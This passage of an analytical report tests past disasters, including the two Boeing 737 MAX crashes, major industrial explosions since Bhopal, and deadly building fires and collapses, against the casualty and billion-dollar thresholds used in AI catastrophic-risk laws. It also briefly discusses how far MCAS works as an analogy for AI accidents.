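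The crew who took over the next morning therefore did not know what had fixed the problem. They had never learned about MCAS either, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and pilot training. According to The Seattle Times, MCAS pushed the nose down more than two dozen times in seven minutes, and the pilots kept raising it by pulling on the column and using the electric trim. They did not recognize the problem as a runaway stabilizer, a fault whose checklist calls for using the cutout switches.

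### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The Ethiopian Airlines crew had more information than the Lion Air crew. On November 6, 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements and telling pilots to use the cutout switches. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive the next day.

The *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), reconstructs the flight second by second. As the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees just after takeoff, the right sensor's never went above 15.3. The stick shaker started, and the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. It engaged on the third attempt and stayed on for about half a minute.

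MCAS activated after the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected. It moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1, on a scale where lower settings push the nose down, and the captain reversed only 0.2 units of that movement. He fully countered the second activation, and the first officer then suggested the cutout switches. A third MCAS command did not move the stabilizer, so the crew had evidently used the switches.

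The crew had cut off the motor as the bulletin instructed, but the stabilizer was still far from where it needed to be. The engines were still near takeoff power, and the aircraft soon exceeded its 340-knot speed limit. At that speed the air pressed so hard on the tail that the first officer could not turn the manual wheel. For two and a half minutes the crew pulled on the columns with an average force of 94 pounds.

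The pilots then apparently switched the electric motor back on. They made two brief nose-up inputs, and about five seconds later MCAS activated for the fourth time. The recording ended 23 seconds later, with the nose more than 40 degrees below the horizon.

### Where the investigators disagree

All the investigations found that MCAS played a central part. They differ on how much responsibility to assign to the crews.

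Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610. According to Molloy (2019) in *Lion Air Flight 610*, they believed that Boeing set events in motion but that the crash would not have happened without other factors, including the misaligned sensor, the incomplete fault report and the crew's difficulty managing many alerts at once.

Ethiopia's investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS alone. None of their ten contributing factors concerns the pilots' performance, according to *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary. The entry also reports that the NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was American-made, agreed that MCAS had started the emergency but thought the crew could have recovered by using more electric trim and controlling the engines' thrust. The NTSB also faulted the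 airline for not preparing its pilots.

France's accident investigator, the BEA, focused on the first minute or so of the flight, before MCAS activated. It wrote that the crew should have responded to the stick shaker with the stall procedure, which begins with disengaging the autopilot and the automatic throttle. Instead, the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot. The BEA also thought the first officer, who had only 361 flight hours, seemed overwhelmed. The airline had distributed the warning about MCAS through an electronic document system, with no way to check that pilots had understood it.

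The agencies disagree about why the sensor failed. AirInsight quotes Ethiopia's investigators blaming production defects. The BEA cites the sensor manufacturer's tests, which indicated an impact with a foreign object, most likely a bird. Flightradar24 reports that the NTSB considered the Ethiopian finding of electrical problems unsupported by evidence.

The NTSB and the BEA are probably right that the Ethiopian crew could have saved the aircraft, since their account of the trim and thrust fits the flight data. But this is a weak defense of the design, because only one of the three crews known to have faced this failure in flight landed safely. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize the problem and correct it. One of its own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. The House Committee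 on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, faults Boeing's assumption, production pressure at the company and the FAA's weak oversight.

### Prosecution and lawsuits

In January 2021, US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS. They agreed to defer prosecution in return for $2.5 billion: a $243.6 million penalty, $500 million for the victims' families and $1.77 billion for airlines. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal.

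Under a new agreement in 2025, Boeing avoided prosecution by agreeing to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million for the families, and to spend $455 million on safety and compliance. The judge dismissed the charge that November at the government's request, although he disagreed with the decision (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). Boeing was never convicted, and the only individual charged, its former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, was acquitted in 2022.

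Juries were still hearing civil cases over the Ethiopian crash in 2026. In August, an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a UN engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. It was the third such damages trial. Finn (2026) reports in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* that Boeing accepted full responsibility for the crash in open court during the trial. The admission means Boeing must pay the families, but it doesn't resolve the investigators' disagreement about the crew.

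### What the crashes cost

Many of the published costs come from Boeing's own accounts. In January 2020 the company put the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, with $8.3 billion for concessions to airlines and the rest for higher production costs. The amounts here are not adjusted for inflation, but adjusting them would not move any of the main totals across the billion-dollar line.

| Cost | Approximate amount | Narrowest money count that includes it |
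|---|---|---|
| The two aircraft, at list price | $240 million | Property loss |
| Concessions to airlines | $8.3 billion | Direct economic loss |
| Boeing's extra production costs | $10.3 billion | Direct economic loss |
| Families' money under the two criminal agreements | $945 million | Total cost |
| Criminal penalties, plus a $200 million securities penalty | $687 million | Total cost |
| Promised safety and compliance spending | $455 million | Total cost |
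| Fall in Boeing's market value | $27 billion in two trading days | None |

The two crashes caused about $240 million in property loss, or roughly $120 million each. These figures use the aircraft's list prices, so the true loss is probably lower. The only other property damage EAIB lists is to the farmland, where the impact left a crater about ten meters deep.

The direct economic loss was about $8.5 billion counting only the aircraft and Boeing's concessions to airlines, or $18.8 billion including Boeing's production costs. The concessions measure the airlines' losses imperfectly because they reflect what Boeing expected to give its customers. But the total would fall below a billion dollars only if the concessions overstated those losses about tenfold.

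The total cost is about $21 billion, plus private settlements with families. That total includes the $1.77 billion for airlines in the 2021 agreement, which Boeing had already counted in its earlier estimates. Most private settlements are confidential, but Malaysiakini reported that, according to Reuters' sources, the first Lion Air families to settle would get at least $1.2 million each. At that rate, 189 settlements would cost at least $227 million. Compensation for the Ethiopian crash would by itself reach a billion dollars at an average of $6.4 million per victim.

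This estimate leaves out lost orders because it is unclear how many the crashes caused. Customers canceled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, but the pandemic had also left airlines with far more aircraft than they needed. The profit Boeing lost on those orders would count as direct economic loss, which is already far above the billion-dollar line. The equity rule excludes the fall in Boeing's market value.

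On a plain reading of the AI laws, the grounding falls outside the narrowest count, because the airlines still owned undamaged aircraft and the laws do not define property damage to include loss of use. Many liability insurance policies do define it that way, and a lawyer could argue that airlines lost property when they lost the use of their aircraft.

### One incident or two

The crashes count as two incidents under the rule used here, because they happened on different continents more than four months apart and a different sensor fault triggered each one. The rule excludes the death of a diver who was recovering bodies from the Java Sea, because that was a separate accident.

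The two crashes could be counted as one incident because both came from the same design decision and regulators responded to them together. The combined incident would have 346 deaths, and its property loss would still be far below a billion dollars. The number of large airliner crashes between 2016 and 2025 would fall from 18 to 17, which barely changes the base rate.

The choice matters more for the wider money counts, because someone has to decide which crash caused the grounding. Regulators let the MAX keep flying after Lion Air 610 and grounded it only after Ethiopian 302. If the whole cost of the grounding belongs to the second crash, the results are as follows:

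| Money count | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 | Both as one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property loss | $0.12 billion | $0.12 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Direct economic loss | Little more than $0.12 billion | $8.4–18.7 billion | $8.5–18.8 billion |
| Total cost | About $0.9–1.4 billion | About $20 billion | About $21 billion |

Only the high end of the range for Lion Air's total cost includes half of the penalties and compliance spending. Splitting the grounding cost equally between the two crashes would put each over a billion dollars in direct economic loss. But regulators might never have grounded the MAX without the second crash, so the unequal split seems fairer.

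Each crash is over the casualty line by itself, so both qualify whether they are counted as one incident or two. The counting would matter if the aircraft had been smaller, because two crashes that killed 30 people each would cross the line only if counted as one incident.

### Why people compare MCAS with AI

People who discuss AI accidents often cite MCAS because its failure involved problems that they also expect from AI. The software acted on false information and kept acting while the pilots tried to stop it. Its designers relied on pilots to catch errors but did not tell them that the system existed. Every aircraft of the model had the same software and therefore the same weakness.

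Engineers wrote MCAS's rules by hand and it followed them as designed, so it was not AI in the modern sense. A modern AI model learns its behavior from data, and its developers often can't explain why it produced a particular output. The MAX crashes are good evidence of the danger of relying on human operators as a backup, but they are little help in estimating how often learned models will behave in ways nobody intended.

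According to Boeing, the redesigned MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract with the control column. Engineers could write those limits directly into the software and test each one. Developers can put similar limits around an AI model, such as restricting which controls it can operate, but retraining the model can also change behavior they did not mean to alter.

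## Chemical and port explosions since Bhopal

An explosion at a chemical plant or port can cross both the casualty and billion-dollar lines because it may wreck the surrounding neighborhood as well as the site, whereas an airliner crash usually crosses only the casualty line. At least 14 industrial explosions have each killed more than 50 people since December 1984, the month of the Bhopal disaster in India. Bhopal was a leak of poison gas rather than an explosion, and its death toll is still disputed.

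### Explosions with more than 50 deaths

The table covers accidental explosions at civilian plants, depots, ports and offshore platforms, and explosions of leaked fuel under city streets.

| Date | Place | What exploded | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 6, 1988 | Piper Alpha platform, UK North Sea | Gas condensate | 167 |
| March 24, 1992 | Dakar, Senegal | Ammonia tank at a peanut-oil plant | 129 |
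| April 22, 1992 | Guadalajara, Mexico | Gasoline in the sewers | Over 200 |
| April 28, 1995 | Daegu, South Korea | Gas from a pipe damaged by construction work | 101 |
| September 14, 1997 | Visakhapatnam, India | Petroleum gas at a refinery | About 60 |
| November 22, 2013 | Qingdao, China | Crude oil in storm drains | 62 |
| August 2, 2014 | Kunshan, China | Metal dust in a car-parts factory | 146 |
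| August 12, 2015 | Tianjin, China | Ammonium nitrate and other chemicals | 173, including 8 missing |
| March 21, 2019 | Xiangshui, China | Chemical waste | 78 |
| August 4, 2020 | Beirut, Lebanon | Ammonium nitrate | Over 200 |
| June 4, 2022 | Sitakunda, Bangladesh | Chemicals at a container depot | 51 |
| September 25, 2023 | Near Stepanakert, Nagorno-Karabakh | Fuel depot | Over 200 |
| April 26, 2025 | Bandar Abbas, Iran | Chemicals in port containers | 57 (an earlier count was 70) |
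| June 30, 2025 | Pashamylaram, India | Probably dust in a cellulose factory | 54, including 8 missing |

The table's 14 entries are a minimum. No worldwide register covers industrial explosions as thoroughly as the aviation databases cover crashes, and nine of the entries date from 2013 or later, which suggests that some older ones are missing. The table also leaves out mines, military ammunition depots, vehicles, illegal refineries and pipelines in open country, and explosions in several of these categories have killed far more than 50 people. Because the table covers only the period since Bhopal, it also omits an explosion at a gas terminal in San Juanico, near Mexico City, that killed about 500 people two weeks earlier.

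Sitakunda has the smallest death toll that crosses the casualty line without counting injuries. Pashamylaram's death toll crosses it only if the missing are counted as dead. Even without the missing, Pashamylaram would cross the line if five of the 33 injured had serious injuries.

Two of the large plant accidents of 2026 had death tolls well below the fifty-casualty line. An explosion at a steel plant in Izmir, Türkiye, killed 16 people, according to Xinhua's *Death toll rises to 16 in Turkish steel plant explosion* (2026). ABC News' *A fire at a gas and chemical plant in Russia's Far East* (2026) reports 15 deaths from a fire in August. A June explosion at Ras Laffan in Qatar is harder to classify because China Daily's *Factory explosion in Ras Laffan leaves 54 injured, 18 missing* (2026) gives only an early count. If all 18 missing people died, 33 serious injuries among the 54 injured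 would put it over the line.

### Beirut, 2020

Ammonium nitrate is a fertilizer that miners also use as an explosive. It is stable under normal conditions. According to the reinsurer Swiss Re's *Analysis of Tianjin Port Explosion*, it begins to decompose at 110°C, decomposes faster above 230°C and can explode at 400°C. A fire can therefore set off a stockpile that has been stored safely for years.

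About 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate reached Beirut in November 2013 on the Rhosus, a cargo ship sailing from Georgia to Mozambique. Port inspectors found the ship unfit to sail, and its owner abandoned it. In 2014 the authorities moved the cargo to Hangar 12, a warehouse in the port. Customs officers repeatedly asked judges for permission to export or sell it, but it stayed there for almost six years.

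On August 4, 2020, a fire broke out in the hangar, which also held fireworks. Sparks from welding on the hangar door may have started it, but the cause is still disputed. The ammonium nitrate exploded shortly after 6 p.m. The FBI later estimated that only about 552 tonnes exploded, a fifth of the original cargo.

The Beirut explosion killed more than 200 people, wounded more than 6,000 and displaced about 300,000, according to the World Bank's *Beirut Rapid Damage and Needs Assessment* (2020), prepared with the European Union and the United Nations. The deaths alone are about four times the fifty-casualty line.

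The assessment puts the blast's physical damage at $3.8 billion to $4.6 billion, measured by the cost of repair or replacement. Housing accounts for $1.9 billion to $2.3 billion, which would cross the billion-dollar line by itself. Damage to transport and the port was only $280 million to $345 million. Lost economic activity added $2.9 billion to $3.5 billion, bringing the direct economic loss to roughly $6.6 billion to $8.1 billion.

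These estimates are rough. The assessors had less than four weeks, and pandemic restrictions kept most of them out of Lebanon, so they relied partly on satellite and drone images. Replacement cost can also overstate the value of old buildings, as it may have done for Baltimore's Key Bridge. But the Beirut explosion crosses both lines on every plausible reading. The lowest damage figure would have to be almost four times too high for the property loss to fall below a billion dollars.

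### Tianjin, 2015

The Tianjin explosions happened at a warehouse that Ruihai International Logistics ran in the city's port. China's State Council investigated, and Xinhua's *Report on the Special Major Fire and Explosion Accident* summarizes its findings. Nitrocellulose, a highly flammable material that must stay damp, dried out in a container, heated up in the summer weather and caught fire. The fire spread to nearby containers and eventually to ammonium nitrate. ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, lists the fire as starting at 10:50 p.m. and the explosions as occurring around 11:30 p.m.

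Ruihai was illegally storing 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, among about 4,900 tonnes of hazardous chemicals in the same area. The Tianjin explosions killed 165 people, and eight more were never found. The dead included 99 firefighters and 11 police officers, according to Philstar's *China probe says stored chemical caused Tianjin blasts* (2016). Another 798 people were injured, 58 of them seriously, so the injuries alone would have crossed the fifty-casualty line.

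The Tianjin blast is less clearly over the billion-dollar line. The official direct economic loss was 6.87 billion yuan, which Beijing Review (2016) converts to about $1.1 billion and The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Government Releases Report on Tianjin Blast* (2016) gives as $1.05 billion. Chinese figures for direct economic loss normally include medical care, compensation and rescue costs, so the property loss alone could be slightly under a billion dollars. In today's dollars the total is about $1.4 billion, which leaves more room to subtract those costs and stay above the line.

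Insurers' figures are much higher. Swiss Re estimated insured losses of $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. That may include some business interruption, but property losses would fall below $1 billion only if more than 60% of the lowest estimate were for something else. The insurers' estimate also seems more believable given what was at the port. The explosions damaged 304 buildings, 7,533 containers and 12,428 cars. If every car was a total loss worth $40,000, the cars alone came to about $500 million. Tianjin therefore very probably crosses the dollar line on property loss, as well as on the wider counts.

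### Three explosions that killed fewer than 50

Toulouse, Texas City and West are among the best-known industrial explosions of this century, but each killed fewer than fifty people. If serious injuries also count, one definitely crosses the casualty line and the other two probably do.

On September 21, 2001, part of a stock of ammonium nitrate waste exploded at a fertilizer plant in Toulouse, France. ARIA's *A phenomenon of exceptional violence* reports that the explosion killed 31 people and put 300 others in hospital for more than six days. The aviation definition of a serious injury requires only 48 hours in hospital, so all 300 count, and there were at least 331 casualties.

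Insurers put the property damage at Toulouse at €1.5 billion to €2.3 billion, or about $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Swiss Re's figure for insured losses is lower, at $1.3 billion in 2015 prices, which is just under $1 billion in 2001 dollars and about $1.8 billion today. In today's dollars, Toulouse crosses the billion-dollar line on either figure. It also crosses the fifty-casualty line, although fewer than 50 people died.

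On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at a BP refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The level had reached 158 feet while their instruments showed about 8. Liquid spouted from a stack, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) lists 15 deaths and 180 injuries, 66 of them serious.

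The 15 deaths and 66 serious injuries make 81 casualties, but the CSB counted an injury as serious if it led to medical treatment, time off or restricted work, which is looser than the aviation definition. For the total to exceed fifty, at least 36 of the injuries would have to meet the stricter definition. They probably did, since most of these workers had several injuries, typically including broken bones, deep cuts or burns.

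The CSB puts the financial losses above $1.5 billion, a figure that covers more than property damage. The property damage it describes includes one badly damaged unit, 50 damaged storage tanks, dozens of damaged trailers and vehicles, and broken windows up to three-quarters of a mile away. It isn't clear that this damage alone reached a billion dollars.

**West, Texas.** On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer store in West set off the ammonium nitrate kept there. The explosion killed 15 people, and hospitals treated more than 260, according to CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016). With 15 dead, 36 serious injuries would cross the casualty line. Hospitals admitted many of the injured, and a medical review, *Beirut Ammonium Nitrate Blast*, lists brain trauma, collapsed lungs and damaged abdominal organs as common injuries at West and Tianjin. West probably crosses the line,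 but the published totals do not prove it.

The explosion in West, Texas, was far below the billion-dollar line. Claims Journal's *Fed Agency Says 80 Dangerous Texas Plants Pose Risk to Public Centers* (2016) puts property damage at about $100 million, and total insurance-related losses were about $230 million.

### Why some explosions kill more people

| Explosion | Quantity | Local time | Warning before the explosion | Deaths |
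|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beirut | 2,750 tonnes delivered, perhaps 552 exploded | Just after 6 p.m. | A fire lasting less than half an hour | Over 200 |
| Tianjin | 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, plus other chemicals | About 11:30 p.m. | A fire lasting about 40 minutes | 173 |
| Toulouse | 20–120 tonnes exploded | 10:17 a.m. | None | 31 |
| Texas City | 7,600 gallons spilled from the stack | 1:20 p.m. | Seconds | 15 |
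| West | 40–60 US tons stored | 7:51 p.m. | A fire lasting about 20 minutes | 15 |

The two explosions with the most ammonium nitrate killed the most people, but quantity explains only part of the difference in harm. The Toulouse explosion may have involved less explosive material than the one in West, yet it killed twice as many people and did at least ten times as much property damage because it happened in a large city, where it damaged 26,000 homes. Swiss Re observes that at both Toulouse and Tianjin, losses in the surrounding area far exceeded those of the company responsible.

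Small decisions about where people work can affect the death toll as much as the size of the nearest town. All 15 people who died at Texas City were contractors in or near trailers beside the unit, and none of the contractors in that area was needed for the restart. If BP had put the trailers elsewhere, the same explosion might have killed nobody. More than 200 people were living on the Piper Alpha platform, and their only way out was the sea.

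The time of day probably kept the toll at West down. An intermediate school 552 feet from the store was empty that evening. *A Strong Case for Prudent School Siting* (Arnold, 2016) reports the CSB's conclusion that a daytime explosion would probably have caused far more casualties, many of them children. But night is not always safer. At Tianjin, many people were at home near the port, where the explosions damaged 17,000 homes.

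A warning helps only if people get away in time. The Texas City operators learned of the spill about 20 seconds before the explosion and had no time to sound the alarm. In Guadalajara, residents complained of gasoline fumes for days, but the authorities did not evacuate the streets that later exploded.

A fire can raise the death toll by drawing in firefighters who don't know what is burning. Emergency responders made up 12 of the 15 dead at West and 110 of the 165 confirmed dead at Tianjin, where crews reportedly did not know about the ammonium nitrate. Without any responders among the victims, Tianjin would still have had 58 dead or missing, enough to cross the fifty-casualty line. After West, the US fire code for hazardous materials changed to call for evacuating everyone within a mile, including firefighters, if they can't put out an ammonium nitrate fire early.

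### What the locations imply for a US law

None of the 14 explosions in the first table happened in the United States. Eleven were in Asia, including four in China. The deadliest industrial accident in US history was also an ammonium nitrate explosion, but it happened in 1947, when a ship exploded at Texas City and killed nearly 600 people.

American explosions are more likely to stand out for their cost. Swiss Re's list of the largest insured losses includes a 1989 explosion at a petrochemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, which killed 23 people and cost insurers $2.4 billion in 2015 prices. The explosion in Xiangshui killed more than three times as many, but its official direct economic loss was about $300 million. Losses reach a billion dollars more easily where buildings and equipment are expensive, so the billion-dollar line may miss disasters in poorer countries that destroy just as many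 homes.

Even in the United States, two plant explosions since 1984, at Texas City and West, probably crossed the casualty line on serious injuries. The worldwide record is more relevant to these laws than the American one. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not require the victims to be in California, or even in the United States, and people around the world use models that Californian companies develop.

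## Building fires and structural collapses

A fire or collapse in a single building can easily kill more than 50 people, but it rarely destroys a billion dollars' worth of property. Since 2000, at least 69 fires and collapses have crossed the casualty line on deaths alone. Twenty-one of these happened from 2016 to 2025, about two a year, which is slightly more than the average for airliner crashes.

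### Fires and collapses with more than 50 deaths

The table covers building fires and collapses of buildings, bridges and cranes. It includes arson but not bombings or mass shootings, such as the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, where gunmen also started a fire. It also leaves out explosions, disasters involving trains, mines or dams, and buildings that fell in earthquakes. Sources often differ by a few deaths.

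| Year | Fires (deaths) | Collapses (deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Kanungu church, Uganda (530); Jiaozuo cinema, China (74); Luoyang shopping center, China (309) | |
| 2001 | Kyanguli school, Kenya (68); Manor Hotel, Philippines (74); Mesa Redonda market, Peru (291) | Hintze Ribeiro Bridge, Portugal (59) |
| 2002 | Ho Chi Minh City trade center, Vietnam (60) | |
| 2003 | Station nightclub, US (100) | |
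| 2004 | Srirangam wedding hall, India (64); Jilin shopping center, China (53); San Pedro Sula prison, Honduras (103); Kumbakonam school, India (94); Asunción supermarket, Paraguay (at least 370); Cromañón nightclub, Argentina (194) | Konya apartments, Türkiye (92) |
| 2005 | Higüey prison, Dominican Republic (134) | Savar garment factory, Bangladesh (64) |
| 2006 | Chittagong textile factory, Bangladesh (85) | Katowice exhibition hall, Poland (65); Moscow market, Russia (66) |
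| 2007 | Kamyshevatskaya nursing home, Russia (63) | Fenghuang bridge, China (64); Can Tho bridge, Vietnam (55) |
| 2008 | Casablanca furniture factory, Morocco (55) | Pétion-Ville school, Haiti (over 90) |
| 2009 | Santika nightclub, Thailand (67); Lame Horse nightclub, Russia (153) | |
| 2010 | Nimtoli district, Bangladesh (over 110); Shanghai apartments, China (53); Santiago prison, Chile (81) | Delhi apartments, India (67) |
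| 2011 | Monterrey casino, Mexico (52); Kolkata hospital, India (90) | |
| 2012 | Comayagua prison, Honduras (about 360); Karachi garment factory, Pakistan (over 250); Dhaka garment factory, Bangladesh (over 110) | |
| 2013 | Kiss nightclub, Brazil (242); Jilin poultry plant, China (119) | Thane apartments, India (74); Rana Plaza, Bangladesh (1,134); Mumbai apartments, India (61) |
| 2014 | | Chennai apartments, India (61); Lagos church guesthouse, Nigeria (116) |
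| 2015 | Valenzuela factory, Philippines (72); Colectiv nightclub, Romania (64) | Mecca crane, Saudi Arabia (111) |
| 2016 | | Fengcheng power plant, China (74); Uyo church, Nigeria (about 160, disputed) |
| 2017 | Grenfell Tower, UK (72) | |
| 2018 | Kemerovo shopping mall, Russia (60); Valencia police station, Venezuela (68) | |
| 2019 | Chawkbazar district, Bangladesh (about 70) | |
| 2020 | | |
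| 2021 | Baghdad hospital, Iraq (82); Nasiriyah hospital, Iraq (at least 60); Rupganj food factory, Bangladesh (52) | Surfside apartments, US (98) |
| 2022 | | Changsha building, China (54); Morbi footbridge, India (141) |
| 2023 | Johannesburg apartments, South Africa (at least 73); Hanoi apartments, Vietnam (56); Qaraqosh wedding hall, Iraq (at least 113) | |
| 2024 | | |
| 2025 | Kartalkaya hotel, Türkiye (78); Kočani nightclub, North Macedonia (63); Kut shopping mall, Iraq (61); Wang Fuk Court, Hong Kong (168) | Jet Set nightclub, Dominican Republic (236); Sidoarjo school, Indonesia (over 60) |
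| 2026, to late November | Gul Plaza shopping mall, Pakistan (80) | |

Two-thirds of these 69 events killed fewer than 100 people, and all but seven killed fewer than 250. Only Rana Plaza killed more than 1,000. Two of the events happened in the United States.

The number of events per year ranges from zero in 2020 and 2024 to seven in 2004, with six in 2025. There were 29 events in the ten years before 2016 and 21 in the ten years since. The drop could be a real improvement or chance. Like the list of explosions, the table gives a minimum count, and older disasters in poorer countries are the easiest to miss.

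The table lists no collapses from 2026. A collapse in Karachi in November had killed 16 people by the time of ABC News' *Death toll from building collapse in southern Pakistan rises to 16* (2026). A collapse in Brooklyn the same month killed at least eight people and injured dozens, according to the early count in NPR's *Casualties continue to rise after Brooklyn building collapses* (2026). With eight dead, the Brooklyn collapse would cross the casualty line if at least 43 of the injuries were serious.

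### Fires just below fifty deaths

Counting only deaths misses many fires that probably cross the fifty-casualty line. Since the start of 2021, 11 fires have killed more than 50 people, and another seven have killed between 41 and 50. One of those seven, in a workers' apartment building in Mangaf, Kuwait, killed exactly 50 people in 2024 and injured about 50 more, so it would cross the line if even one of those injuries was serious.

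Two more of the seven happened in 2026. A bar fire in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana on New Year's Day killed 41 people and injured over 100, according to Associated Press' *A look at some of the deadliest fires* (2026), so it crosses the fifty-casualty line if at least ten of the injuries were serious. A Bangkok bar fire in July crosses the line even on the first day's figures. ABC News' *Fire at a music bar in Bangkok kills at least 27 people* (2026) reports 27 people killed and 25 critically injured, for a total of 52. The death toll later rose to 41, but any of the critically injured who died were already counted in that total.

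Small collapses, far below the fifty-casualty line, together kill many more people than large ones. India recorded 8,756 deaths in structural collapses from 2018 to 2022, about five a day. The Morbi footbridge collapse, the only Indian one in the table from those years, accounts for less than 2% of the total.

### Flammable cladding and linings

On June 14, 2017, a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a 24-story block of public housing in London. It started in a fridge-freezer in a fourth-floor apartment, spread out around the kitchen window, and ignited the cladding panels that the landlord had recently added to the outside walls. Each panel had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminum. The fire reached the top of the building within half an hour. The fire brigade was telling residents to stay in their apartments, which is good advice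 only if the building can keep a fire inside the apartment where it starts.

Wang Fuk Court, a Hong Kong housing estate, also burned from the outside, where contractors had covered its towers in scaffolding and netting for a renovation. On November 26, 2025, a fire spread through seven of the high-rise blocks and killed 168 people. The Straits Times' *Hong Kong wraps up probe into ‘preventable’ deadly fire* (2026) calls this the worst toll in a residential building fire since 1980. It counts as one incident because a single fire spread from block to block.

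The Wang Fuk Court fire probably started when a cigarette set paper alight on a flat roof, a judge-led committee concluded in October 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Hong Kong authorities charge two firms and seven people with manslaughter* (2026). The scaffolding nets, which were not fire-retardant, helped the fire spread. Lawyers at the inquiry said that contractors had also blocked escape routes and disabled fire systems. Local building rules may have contributed, since they deal mostly with fires that start indoors, two professors told the committee, according to Wong's *Wang Fuk Court fire result of 'systemic failure' in policy* (2026).

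### Too few ways out

On January 27, 2013, fireworks used in a performance at the Kiss nightclub in Santa Maria, Brazil, ignited acoustic foam on the ceiling. The electricity failed, and people in the dark could not find the only exit. The fire killed 242 people and injured at least 630.

Ten years earlier, a band's fireworks ignited foam at the Station nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island. Most of the crowd headed for the front door, where people fell and blocked the way. The fire killed 100 people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology later burned a replica of part of the club. Conditions became deadly in about 90 seconds without sprinklers but stayed survivable in a second test with them.

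On March 16, 2025, sparks from indoor fireworks set fire to the ceiling of the Pulse nightclub in Kočani, North Macedonia. About 650 people were inside, and 63 died. Safety officials had understood the danger for two decades, but the club had no proper license, no sprinklers, one fire extinguisher and too few exits. These fires keep happening mostly because owners ignore known precautions and inspectors let them, so better knowledge alone is unlikely to make them less frequent.

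### Neglected structural damage

Collapses often give much longer warning than fires. In 2018, an engineer inspecting Champlain Towers South, a 12-story apartment building in Surfside, Florida, reported that water had damaged the concrete slab under the pool deck because the waterproofing had failed. On June 24, 2021, while the owners were still preparing for about $15 million of repairs, the deck collapsed, followed by much of the tower, killing 98 people. NIST's investigators have also found that the original design made the deck too weak, so neglect may not be the whole explanation.

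Rana Plaza, an eight-story building near Dhaka, collapsed on April 24, 2013, killing 1,134 people. Large cracks had appeared the day before, and a bank on the lower floors had sent its staff home. Managers of the garment factories upstairs ordered their workers back on the morning of the collapse.

The roof of the Jet Set nightclub in Santo Domingo fell on a concert crowd on April 8, 2025, killing 236 people. Government investigators blamed poor maintenance and the weight the owners had added to the roof over the years.

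### The dollar line at Grenfell and Surfside

Grenfell is a good test because the fire led to very large costs, though little of the money was for the tower itself. Even at a generous £1 million for each of the building's 129 apartments, the property loss would be £129 million, or about $165 million at the time. Residents' belongings would add far too little to reach a billion dollars.

The Grenfell fire probably cost more than $1 billion in total. By 2023, press estimates had reached nearly £1.2 billion ($1.5 billion), including rehousing, compensation and the public inquiry.

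The largest sum is for making other buildings safe. In 2024, the UK's National Audit Office reported a government estimate of £12.6 billion to £22.4 billion for fixing dangerous cladding on medium and high-rise housing in England. The central figure was £16.6 billion (about $21 billion), about a hundred times a generous estimate of the tower's value. This is a cost of preventing future fires. The tower fire revealed a defect those other buildings already had but did not damage them, much as the second 737 MAX crash revealed a defect in aircraft that were still intact.

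After the Grenfell fire, some owners of apartments with similar cladding could not sell them, and a lawyer might call that a loss of property. The equity exclusion in the AI laws seems to be meant for company shares, and it is unclear whether it also covers home equity. Even if these losses counted, they came from the defect and lenders' reaction to it, so they would be hard to attribute to the fire.

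Surfside is easier to misjudge because the main published figure is a $1.02 billion settlement, which a judge approved in 2022. Some summaries of the disaster now give $1 billion as the property damage, but most of the settlement compensated families for deaths. Owners received about $96 million for their property. The building had 136 apartments, so at an average of $2 million each, the tower would have been worth $272 million, including land that the collapse did not destroy.

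| Disaster | Property loss | Largest published figure | What that figure mostly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenfell Tower | Under $0.2 billion | About $21 billion | Repairs to other buildings |
| Surfside | Under $0.3 billion | $1.02 billion | Compensation for deaths |

Wang Fuk Court probably came closest of the 69 to a billion dollars in property loss. The fire affected 1,984 families, according to Global Times' *HKSAR housing chief resigns over deadly Wang Fuk Court fire* (2026). If all of them lost their homes, the average loss would have to be about $504,000 to reach a billion dollars. Hong Kong apartments can sell for that much, but the price includes a share of the land, and the estate was subsidized housing, so the property loss was probably lower.

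Most of the other buildings in the table were clubs, factories, prisons and ordinary housing, worth far less than a billion dollars. A single building has to be exceptionally valuable for its loss to cross the billion-dollar line. Even restoring Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris after the 2019 fire, which killed nobody, cost about €700 million, or roughly $800 million. Fires reach a billion dollars more easily when they destroy whole neighborhoods, as wildfires sometimes do.

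### The Morandi Bridge

On August 14, 2018, a section of the Morandi Bridge in Genoa, Italy, fell about 45 meters with dozens of vehicles on it. The collapse killed 43 people, eight fewer than the deaths-only test requires. Another 16 were injured, so the collapse crosses the casualty line if at least half of them had serious injuries, as they probably did after a fall from that height.

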